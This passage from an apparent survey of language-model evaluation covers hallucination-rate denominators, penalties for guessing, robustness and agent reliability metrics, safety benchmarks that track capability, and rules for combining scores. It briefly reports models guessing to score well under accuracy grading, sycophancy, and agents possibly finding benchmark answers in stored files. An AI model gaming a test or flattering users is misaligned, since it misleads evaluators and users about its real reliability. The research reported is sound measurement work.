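| Questions not answered correctly | 12/30 = 40% | 20/50 = 40% | 0 points |

All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The first gives the number of false answers to expect when someone sends the model many questions. The second gives the chance that an answer the reader already has is false. The third gives how often the model produces a false answer when it fails to give the right one. This rate is 40% in both conditions, so the stress has reduced what the model gets right without making it more likely to guess. Reporting only the third figure would suggest that the stress had no effect on factuality, even though users see eight more false answers per 100 questions.

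The current leaderboards also use different denominators. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its headline is a net score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all questions and multiplied by 100. It also reports a "hallucination rate" with the third denominator. FACTS Parametric and Search rank models by accuracy over all questions, and report accuracy over attempts and the share of questions declined alongside it. For the model above, these measures would be:

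| Leaderboard | Measure | Clean | Stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Net score | 58 | 30 |
| | Hallucination rate | 40% | 40% |
| SimpleQA Verified | F1 | 76.9% | 58.8% |
| FACTS Parametric, FACTS Search | Accuracy, all questions | 70% | 50% |
| | Accuracy, attempts only | 85.4% | 71.4% |
| | Share declined | 18% | 30% |

The choice of denominator can also reverse a comparison between two models' error rates. On FACTS Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the questions correctly and declined 1.4%, while GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and declined 67.6%. GPT-5 mini was wrong on 16% of all questions and Gemini on 22%, but half of GPT-5 mini's attempts were wrong, compared with 22% of Gemini's. AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. By that measure, the rates would be 20% for GPT-5 mini and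 94% for Gemini, so Gemini would look much worse despite answering far more questions correctly.

In the latest results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. It therefore gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, which is about 57% of the questions it does not answer correctly. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed at 8% by LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it is very small. A model can have a rate of 8% without knowing much. If it gets 10 of 100 questions right, gets 7 wrong and declines the rest, its hallucination rate is 7/90, or 8%, although 41% of its answers are false.

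High hallucination rates are just as easy to misread. Live in the Future, a website, reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly on the earlier version of the test and had a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate covers only the 43% of questions it did not answer correctly, so it gave false answers to about 37% of all questions and about 39% of those it attempted. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, because the revision removed questions that most models could answer.

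The newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.2 led on FACTS Grounding with 76.2%, while the best score on the FACTS image questions was only 46.9%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Question selection lowers the FACTS Parametric scores, as it does for SimpleQA Verified, because Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer.

### The argument about guessing

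Under plain accuracy grading, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model with a 30% chance of guessing right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai et al. (2025) argue that this is a main reason hallucinations persist. Developers select and train models to do well on benchmarks, so benchmarks that give no credit for abstention encourage guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai et al. reviewed, nine graded answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, could still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with some hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the criticism to the reward models used in training.

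Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the prompt. The evaluator picks a threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance q of being right then gains by answering if

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad q>t.$$

The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%. With a penalty of 3, the model with 100 questions scores 70 − 36 = 34 points on the clean version and 50 − 60 = −10 under stress. It would have scored 0 under stress by declining every question, so answering left it worse off, which the fall in accuracy from 70% to 50% does not show.

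Test results support the claim that accuracy favours guessing. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5 mini declined often and made far fewer errors. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5 mini became the more accurate model. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis measured accuracies of 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 56% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but net scores of 33 and 16. The newer model was therefore wrong on about 22% of the questions and the older one on about 40%, yet the older one would rank higher by accuracy.

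The 2026 experiment also tested whether stating the penalty changes which methods look worthwhile. The two-sample check lowered the accuracy of all four models under ordinary grading, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the experiment used a different check, which chose the better of the two answers and never declined to answer. The gain at zero therefore shows that a second sample is useful, but it does not show that a model can abstain and still have high accuracy.

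Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They declined more questions as the penalty rose, but without the check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to follow explicit scoring rules and still guess when a question comes without them.

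Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own version of SimpleQA Verified, takes the opposite approach. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, its prompt has told models since August 2026 that wrong answers carry no penalty and that they should always give their best guess. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so the old scores partly measured willingness to answer. The instruction reduced the average share of questions declined from 15% to under 1%. Epoch's accuracy score is now a better measure of what models know, but it does not measure whether they would admit ignorance.

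The figures for the Claude models also somewhat weaken the argument about incentives. If developers trained their models only to score well on accuracy benchmarks, none would release a model that declines four questions out of five. OpenAI's own models have also become more likely to decline. GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the FACTS Parametric questions and o3 only 1.9%, although o3's accuracy was slightly higher. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Insights* reports that GPT-5 also guessed less than o3 on AssistantBench, a web search test, and was right more often when it answered. Accuracy grading rewards guessing, but developers evidently respond to other pressures as well.

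Penalizing wrong answers can reward excessive caution. When Jackson and colleagues first ran AA-Omniscience, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, only three of 36 models had a positive net score, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Reporting accuracy next to the net score would show that such a program answered nothing correctly.

### Rewording, unfamiliar facts and bad sources

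The leaderboards run their questions under one set of conditions, so they measure factuality but not its robustness. DefAn, a benchmark that Rahman, Anwar and colleagues introduced in 2024, stresses models by paraphrasing each question several ways. Each question has one definite answer, such as a date, number or name, so the same answer key applies to every wording. The benchmark has more than 75,000 prompts in eight subject areas and reports factual errors, failures to answer in the requested form, and consistency across paraphrases.

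On the public part of DefAn, the six models tested gave factually wrong answers 59% to 82% of the time, and their average consistency ranged from 21% to 61%. The models are now old, but the design is still useful because it combines an answer key with repeated wordings. An evaluator can therefore separate wrong answers that a model repeats in every wording from those that appear in only some, which neither SimpleQA nor a consistency check can do alone. The overall error rates do not measure the increase in hallucination rate. To calculate that increase, an evaluator would compare the paraphrases with repeated runs of the original wording.

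Kumar and Mishra expect unfamiliar inputs to increase hallucination because they can fall outside what a model has learned. Kalai and colleagues explain one such case mathematically. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear exactly once, the model should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays after pretraining. The result assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model is well calibrated. Later training can teach the model to decline instead. An evaluator could test for the effect by asking for the birthdays of famous and obscure people in identical words and comparing the rates of correct, incorrect and declined answers.

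Noisy context is a common problem for systems that search for documents before answering. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023), Chen, Lin and colleagues mixed useful documents with others on the same topic that did not contain the answer. When 80% of the documents lacked the answer, the accuracy of that year's ChatGPT fell from 96% to 76%. When they supplied only documents without the answer, no model declined to answer in more than half of the cases. This second test is closer to a test of hallucination, because the right response is to decline.

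A model that repeats a false claim from a document it was given fails a metric of truth but passes a metric of faithfulness to the document. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on documents with altered facts, such as drug dosages and Olympic records. The models replaced their own correct answers with the altered ones more than 60% of the time, though less often when the alteration was implausible. Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question would do little to detect these errors, because a model that copies "50 mg" from the document will probably copy it every time. Its semantic entropy could then fall while its false answers become more frequent.

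## How far the measures agree with one another

When a model copies false figures from a document, its semantic entropy is low but its error rate is high. If such disagreements between measures were rare, an evaluator could rely on accuracy alone, which is easy to measure. Researchers disagree about how rare they are, partly because some metrics are defined so that they rise and fall with accuracy.

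### Correlations in HELM

Liang and colleagues provided the first large body of evidence in 2022. For each HELM scenario, they calculated the correlation between every pair of metrics across 30 models, all now obsolete. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated in every scenario.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) attributes the correlation of accuracy with robustness and fairness partly to how it measured the latter two. Both scores are accuracy on altered text, and under HELM's worst-case rule neither can exceed clean accuracy. If 30 models had clean accuracies spread evenly between 30% and 90%, and typing errors lowered each model's accuracy by a random 5 to 15 points, the correlation between clean and altered-text accuracy would be about 0.99, even though the size of the drop was unrelated to clean accuracy. HELM's correlations therefore show that more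 accurate models also tended to have higher accuracy on altered text, but not that they lost less.

There were also large exceptions. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the text contained misspellings and similar changes.

Accuracy did not consistently predict calibration. On OpenBookQA, more accurate models were better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, which also tests common sense, more accurate models had larger calibration errors, with a correlation above 0.85.

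Two metrics concerned with fairness also conflicted. Models with higher fairness scores tended to mention men and women less equally in the text they wrote, with an average correlation above 0.5. Toxicity had almost no correlation with the other metrics, mainly because nearly every model's toxicity rate was close to zero, which left little variation between models to compare with their other scores.

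### The case for measuring accuracy alone

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* makes the strongest case against measuring robustness separately from task performance. A team from IBM, MIT and the Weizmann Institute tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, ranging from film reviews (IMDB) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) to graduate-level science (GPQA). They ran each of 100 questions per dataset in 24 configurations, varying the wording, the number of worked examples, the stray characters in the prompt and the temperature. They measured robustness by strict agreement, the share of questions on which all 24 answers matched.

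Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in agreement. On IMDB, accuracy was 95–97% and agreement was 81–94%. The team concludes that models become robust on a task by mastering it, and that robustness is not mainly a trait of the model. They suggest that researchers could put less emphasis on measuring robustness, and that models are ready for use on older tasks they have mastered.

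Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA, and differences between datasets account for about 87% of the variance in the published accuracy scores. The 92.4% therefore mostly reflects differences between easy and hard datasets, which makes it more useful for deciding which tasks to give a model than for choosing between models for one task.

Two models can have nearly the same accuracy on a dataset but very different agreement. On BoolQ, the accuracies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart, but agreement was 78% for the larger model and 56% for the smaller one, a gap too large to explain by chance. The smaller model was right about 94% of the time but changed its answer at least once on 44 of the 100 questions. It had also mastered the original GSM8K problems, but its worst-case performance on reworded versions was far lower.

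Agreement also rises with accuracy for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions in a four-option test, always gives those answers, and makes a fresh random guess each time on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$A=k+\frac{1-k}{4}.$$

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its 24 guesses at the same question will almost never all match, so its strict agreement is about k, which equals (4A − 1)/3, where A is its accuracy. That is 96% for a model with 97% accuracy and 27% for one with 45%. In a group of such models, accuracy would explain all of the variance in agreement, so measuring agreement would add nothing. Real models deviate from this relationship, as the two gpt-oss models do, and measuring agreement separately helps find those deviations.

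To test whether chance could explain the agreement, the team compared it with a random baseline in which every answer has the same independent probability of being right. At 80% accuracy, the chance of 24 right answers in a row is 0.5%. The models beat the baseline by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 on BoolQ.

Some questions are easier than others. A model that always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right has an agreement of at least 80%, far above the baseline. Beating the baseline therefore shows that a model's right answers are concentrated on certain questions, as almost anyone's would be on a test, and is not evidence that mastery causes robustness.

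In ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, performance and robustness had a correlation of 0.91 at the level of whole datasets. For individual models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions, where 14 models scored between 62% and 92%, but −0.11 on FinQA, where no model scored above 47%.

Most of that difference is due to Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 4% on FinQA but had the highest robustness, 0.63. Without it, the correlation on FinQA is 0.61. ToRR calculates robustness as 1 minus the average range of a model's scores on each question, so a model that fails every version of a question counts as perfectly robust on it. Accuracy is therefore a much better guide to robustness on tasks that most models can do.

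The team left out closed models because of cost, and did not test strong attacks or tool use. They warn that their conclusions may not extend to these cases. In the science conversations with planted false premises, for instance, GPT-5.6 had a better clean score than GPT-5.5 but a worse score under stress.

### Accuracy and reliability in agents

Rabanser and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the reliability of agents is independent of their capability and should be measured separately. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other was the corrected set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench.

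The researchers repeated each task five times, changed the instructions, tools and data formats, and asked the agents for their confidence. They also had GPT-4o check the records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

Four of the twelve metrics measure how consistent the agent is in its outcomes, the kinds of action it takes, the order of those actions and the resources it uses. Three are retention ratios, and three measure predictability (calibration, AUROC and the Brier score). The other two measure how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

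Accuracy rose steadily over about two years, but overall reliability, an average that excludes the safety metrics, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate agent solved 80.0% of its tasks, but its confidence was almost useless for identifying the ones it failed, with an AUROC of 0.54 that tied for the lowest of the 15 agents.

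After publishing a first version, the researchers removed GAIA's answers and the benchmark's name from the files and blocked common sites that host copies. Some agents could have found the answers in a file stored alongside the task or in copies online, and file names revealed which benchmark they were taking.

The other correction was to outcome consistency. The original formula, given in Princeton's *Methodology*, divided the variance of an agent's results on a task by p(1 − p), where p is its success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. If four of five runs succeed, the sample variance is 0.2 and p(1 − p) is 0.16. The score is then 1 − 0.2/0.16, or −0.25, which the software raised to zero. Every task with mixed results therefore scored zero. The corrected formula, (2p − 1)², gives 0.36 when four of five runs succeed.

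Princeton attributes the error to the sample variance, which divides by the number of runs minus one. But dividing by the number of runs would have made the ratio 1 (for example, 0.16/0.16) and the score exactly zero for every mixed task. The new denominator, which is 0.25 for every task, fixes the problem. The old metric was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result, a legitimate but much stricter measure. *New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, gives outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%, which are not comparable with the current range of 0.55 to 0.87.

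### Testing the claim of independence

The tracker's scores make it possible to check how closely each metric follows accuracy. These are the correlations across the 15 agents, using averages over the two benchmarks:

| Metric | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brier score (higher is better here) | 0.93 |
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.83 |
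| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |
| Robustness to paraphrases | 0.12 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.05 |

With only 15 agents, two unrelated metrics would have a correlation beyond ±0.5 about one time in twenty, so the middle rows are uncertain. The top rows show clearly that calibration, the Brier score and overall reliability all follow accuracy closely.

Calibration and Brier scores rise with accuracy largely because of how they are calculated. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence after every task. If it solves 16.7% of its tasks, like the least accurate agent on the tracker, its calibration score (1 minus the calibration error) is 0.27 and its Brier score (also subtracted from 1) is 0.32. If it solves 80%, the scores are 0.90 and 0.83. It looks far more predictable, although its confidence still doesn't distinguish the tasks it solves from those it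 fails. The real agents with those accuracies had Brier scores of 0.43 and 0.81. The Brier score is the predictability part of overall reliability, so it also raises the overall score as accuracy increases.

Accuracy restricts outcome consistency most when it is very high or very low. If an agent's average success rate is A, its outcome consistency is at least (2A − 1)². At 50% accuracy, outcome consistency can take any value from 0 to 1, but at 95% it must be at least 0.81. The metric therefore distinguishes best between agents that fail about half the time.

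The retention ratios appear independent of accuracy partly because they hardly vary. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for tool faults, so the low correlation resembles the one for toxicity in HELM. Ratios are also noisy for weak agents. If an agent solves four of 26 tasks, one success more or less under stress changes its ratio by 0.25. Robustness to paraphrases varies more, from 0.76 to 0.96, so its low correlation with accuracy is better evidence that it measures something accuracy does not.

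On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relationship between robustness and task difficulty, except possibly for paraphrases. The apparent conflict with the finding that agreement rises as tasks get easier may arise because the two teams used different comparison rules. If stress lowers accuracy from 90% to 81% on easy tasks and from 40% to 36% on hard ones, the retention ratio is 0.9 for both, but strict agreement would normally be much lower on the hard tasks. Agents can also be less consistent on a benchmark where they are less accurate. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's consistency is 0.84 on the benchmark where its accuracy is 79.5%, and 0.61 on the other, where its accuracy is 62.8%.

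How far reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on the scale. Between the lowest- and highest-ranked agents on the tracker, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability rises much less in absolute terms, but it starts much closer to its maximum. Relative to the room for improvement, the lag is much smaller. The highest-ranked agent's failure rate is 70% lower than the lowest-ranked agent's, and its distance from perfect reliability is 58% lower.

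Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight-line projection from their first set of results reached perfect reliability in three years. They doubt the projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### When accuracy makes other measures redundant

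An agent that succeeds every time is consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting 100% confidence. A model that is always right is also equally accurate for every group. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their metrics would be redundant in this case, but argue that current agents are far from perfect, that benchmarks keep getting harder, and that two agents with the same accuracy can still fail in different ways.

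Pairs of agents on the tracker with similar accuracy support the last point:

| Rank on the tracker | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to paraphrases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 49.9% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

A company that has staff check the least confident results would do better with the second-place agent than the third-place one, even though the second-place agent is slightly less accurate. The choice between the other two depends on whether varied instructions or varying results are the bigger problem. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because half of each average comes from only 26 tasks.

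The two sides of this dispute agree about perfect accuracy but disagree about how close to it a model has to be. The team that studied agreement treats 95–97% accuracy on film reviews as mastery. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan would worry about reliability in unsupervised high-stakes work until accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%.

Both can be reasonable, depending on how serious a failure is. If a model sorts 1,000 film reviews a day for a market survey and gets 30 wrong, it hardly matters which 30. If an agent issues 1,000 refunds a day with 99% accuracy, it gets ten wrong, and it matters a great deal whether the company can predict which ones.

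### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question about safety benchmarks. The title is their word for presenting general capability gains as safety progress. They first scored the capability of 26 chat models using 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K. The score is the first principal component, the weighted combination of results that captures the most variation between models, in this case 70.8%. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher safety score is always better.

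| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Using the stated facts, whatever the stereotype | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions for different groups | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | No preference for stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
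| BBQ, ambiguous questions | No stereotyped guesses | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. TruthfulQA and ETHICS therefore behaved like two more capability tests. An evaluator who added TruthfulQA to MMLU would have learned little more about how those models differed.

The two halves of BBQ correlated quite differently with capability. The clear questions mostly test reading comprehension, which improves with capability, but more capable models tended to do slightly worse on the ambiguous questions. Averaging the two halves into one bias score would hide this difference and could make better reading look like less prejudice.

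Sycophancy scores have a strong correlation with capability, at −0.67, although Ren and colleagues describe it as low because it is negative. An evaluator could have predicted much of a model's sycophancy from its capability. The benchmark was still worth running, because more capable models did worse on it and their rising scores on other benchmarks would not have shown this. The models are more than two years old, and developers have had time to train against sycophancy, so the relationship may have changed.

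Calibration results depended on the metric, even for the same answers to the same MMLU questions. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. Ren and colleagues consider the Brier score suitable for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, but misleading for comparing calibration across models.

Ren and colleagues' low figure for calibration error contrasts with the 0.91 for calibration on the agent tracker. One likely reason is that they took confidence from the models' probabilities, whereas the agents rated their own confidence after each task. All 15 agents were overconfident on τ-bench, so solving more tasks brought their accuracy closer to their confidence.

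### Which measures to add to accuracy

A low correlation with accuracy doesn't by itself make a metric worth adding, because random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero. To check whether a metric measures anything stable, an evaluator can split the questions into two halves and calculate the metric for every model on each half. If the models that do well on one half also do well on the other, the metric reflects a real difference between them. Otherwise, the test needs more questions or the metric should be dropped. This check matters most for bias scores, which can change considerably with the layout of the prompt.

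A metric can still be useful when it correlates highly with another. Stressed accuracy follows clean accuracy closely across many models, but a developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know whether it is an exception, like TNLG v2. To show how far the model falls from the trend, the evaluator should report its drop or its effective robustness as well as its stressed score.

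When models have similar accuracy on a task they often fail, the results above support also reporting each model's agreement across rewordings and, if someone will act on the model's confidence, its AUROC. When models differ widely in accuracy, the Brier score adds much less to the comparison, because most of the difference in their Brier scores will come from accuracy. Accuracy may be enough for a task that a model almost always gets right and where a rare mistake does little harm.

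None of this covers deliberate attacks. The few inputs an attacker looks for barely affect a model's average accuracy, so evaluators of a system open to the public should measure attack success directly, however accurate the model is.

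## Combining several measures into one verdict

An evaluator who has measured several properties of two models may still have to recommend one of them. A composite score reduces each model's results to a single number. To calculate it, the evaluator puts the measures on a common scale, chooses a weight for each and picks a rule for combining them. Any of these choices can change which model scores higher.

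### Putting measures on one scale

Calibration error, hallucination rate and gaps between groups should be low, whereas accuracy should be high. Evaluators usually subtract the first three from a maximum so that a higher number is better for every measure. *Dynaboard* does this for memory, subtracting the gigabytes a model uses from 16 to get "memory saved".

Measures on the same scale can still have very different influence on an average if scores vary more on some than on others. In September 2025, Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, ranked 11 models by their mean score on five long-document tasks. Scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.70 on the HotPotQA question-answering task, but only from 0.11 to 0.18 on summarizing novels. The gap between the best and worst scores made a difference of 0.07 to the overall mean for HotPotQA and only 0.013 for summarization, so HotPotQA had about five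 times as much influence. Llama 4 Scout scored highest on summarization but came eighth overall.

An evaluator can give every task the same range of scores by setting the worst model on each task to 0 and the best to 1. On these results, that would put Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ahead of Amazon Nova Premier by 0.58 to 0.54, although its published mean is slightly lower (0.497 versus 0.500). But each task had only 100 questions, and stretching a narrow range of scores also magnifies the noise in them. The rescaled scores also change whenever a new model is the best or worst on a task.

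Another option is the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a model's result is above or below the average. Dynaboard rejects it because a single extreme value can distort the result. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT, an older language model, had an F1 score of 64.8, and a program that always gave the most common answer had 32.4. The program still had the better average z-score (0.10 versus 0.06) because it was fast, used little memory, and scored 100 for both robustness and fairness, as its answer never changed.

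*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical framework to place many benchmarks on one scale. This makes sense for benchmarks that mostly reflect the same general ability. It is less suitable for robustness measures, because some of them barely correlate with accuracy and a single scale would lose much of the information they add.

### Exchange rates between measures

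Dynaboard's own composite, the Dynascore, converts every measure into points of performance before averaging:

$$\text{Dynascore}(x)=\sum_M w_M\,\frac{M(x)}{r_M},$$

where M(x) is model x's score on measure M, $w_M$ is the weight of the measure, and $r_M$ is its exchange rate, the amount of M that is worth one point of performance. If the rate for memory were 0.5 GB, each gigabyte saved would be worth two points.

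To estimate the rate, Dynaboard sorts the models by performance and looks at each pair of neighbours. It divides their difference in M by their difference in performance, ignores the sign, and averages the results over all pairs. The idea comes from economics. If developers accept a certain cost in memory for a more accurate model, their choices reveal roughly what they think accuracy is worth.

The estimate is unstable when two neighbours perform almost equally well. On the sentence task, ALBERT and T5 differ by 0.13 points in performance and 8.44 GB in memory, a rate of 65 GB per point. The average rate from the published figures is about 12 GB per point, and nine tenths of that comes from this one pair. Without T5, the rate would be about 1 GB per point, so each gigabyte saved would count more than ten times as much.

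Ignoring the sign causes a further problem for robustness. Dynaboard calculates a rate of trade-off between accuracy and robustness even when a model is better than its neighbour on both, so there is no trade-off to measure. This happens often because accuracy and stressed accuracy usually rise together.

By default, Dynaboard gives performance half the weight and splits the rest equally among the other measures, because equal weights would favour tiny programs that do nothing useful. Users can change the weights, and the ranking updates immediately. In one example, seven models were ranked on judging whether reviews are positive. Moving weight to speed and memory raised FastText, a small and fast older model, from last to third. It overtook T5 despite a performance score of 53 to T5's 73. An engineer with a very small device might want that result, but most other users would not.

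### Six rules applied to two models

Suppose two models have the following scores on the five families of measures, all scaled so that 1 is best:

| | Performance | Consistency | Calibration | Fairness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The verdict depends on the rule used to combine the scores. The last column gives the factuality score A would need if its other four scores stayed the same, which shows how far A's strengths can make up for its weakness.

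| Rule | Model A | Model B | Factuality A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.85 | 0.82 | Above 0.45 to lead |
| Geometric mean | 0.84 | 0.82 | Above 0.54 to lead |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.82 | Above 0.82 to lead |
| At least 0.75 on every measure | Fails | Passes | 0.75 to pass as well |
| Mean win rate | 0.8 | 0.2 | Any score |
| Uncombined profile | No verdict | No verdict | – |

With an arithmetic mean, a point gained on one measure fully offsets a point lost on another. A leads B by a total of 0.37 across four measures and trails by 0.22 in factuality, so A has the higher mean.

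The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so it responds to proportional changes. A fall from 0.60 to 0.50 lowers it more than a fall from 0.95 to 0.85, and a zero on any measure makes it zero. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a high score in one area would no longer fully offset a low one in another. But A still leads even with a factuality of 0.55, so the geometric mean is a fairly weak safeguard against a low score unless that score is very low.

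If the verdict is the minimum score, a high score on one measure cannot offset a low score on another. The minimum is also the rule most sensitive to the choice of scale, because one measure with naturally low scores can determine every comparison. If every model scores between 0.3 and 0.5 on factuality and above 0.7 on everything else, the minimum ranks the models by factuality alone.

With thresholds, a high score on one measure cannot make up for a failing score on another, but differences above the required level are ignored. A threshold of 0.75 also fails a model that scores 0.749 and passes one that scores 0.751, a distinction that few tests are precise enough to support. If several models pass, the evaluator needs another rule to choose between them. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022), which applies the Dynascore to search systems,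 suggests removing systems that miss a threshold for accuracy, speed or cost, and then ranking the rest by a weighted score.

Reporting the measures separately leaves the trade-off to the reader. Levinson and Feldman do this, describing their taxonomy as "a flexible framework, not a metric", so that organizations can match a model to its intended use. Separate scores show A's low factuality, which every combined score in the table except the minimum would hide. But somebody still has to choose a model, and without a written rule, the choice may depend on whichever score that person noticed most.

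### Measures as voters

A model's win rate against another model is the share of measures on which it scores higher. Its mean win rate is the average over all the other models:

$$W_i=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij},$$

where m is the number of models and $w_{ij}$ is model i's win rate against model j. The rule needs no common scale, because it uses only the order of the scores. It also ignores their size, so A would keep its win rate of 0.8 even if its factuality fell to zero.

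Suppose four more models join the comparison, each scoring below both A and B on the first four measures, but above A and below B on factuality. A beats each newcomer on four of the five measures, so its mean win rate stays at 0.80. B beats each newcomer on all five, so its mean win rate rises to (0.2 + 4 × 1)/5, or 0.84. B now ranks above A, although neither model has changed. With three newcomers, A and B would have tied.

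The verdict depends on which models are compared, so a developer could push B ahead of A by submitting four weak versions of B. One could still defend the new order, since the added models show that A's factuality is poor compared with that of other models.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, explain this by treating a benchmark as an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule for three or more candidates can produce a ranking whatever the votes, respect unanimous preferences, prevent any one voter from deciding everything, and always order two candidates independently of a third. Mean win rate fails the last condition, since the order of two models can depend on a third.

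Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, but Zhang and Hardt find that averages of scores are unstable too. Replacing half of a task's answer key with random labels halves the expected differences between models on that task without changing their expected order, so the task has half as much influence on the mean. Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture of random labels that would change each ranking most. The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed, the more its ranking could change. The correlation was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for benchmarks that use win rates, where they added models instead of random labels.

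These are worst cases, and ordinary changes would usually do less damage. The result is still a problem for robustness evaluation, because the measures most worth adding to accuracy are those that rank models differently, and these also make a composite score less stable.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing mean scores with rules from voting theory. One such rule, pairwise majority, ranks one model above another if it wins on more measures. If model A beats model B on four measures and loses on one, adding other models to the comparison cannot reverse their order.

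Majority voting can, however, produce a cycle, in which no ranking of the models agrees with every pairwise result. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM's results on formal logic questions, with accuracy, response time and answer length as the voters. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length.

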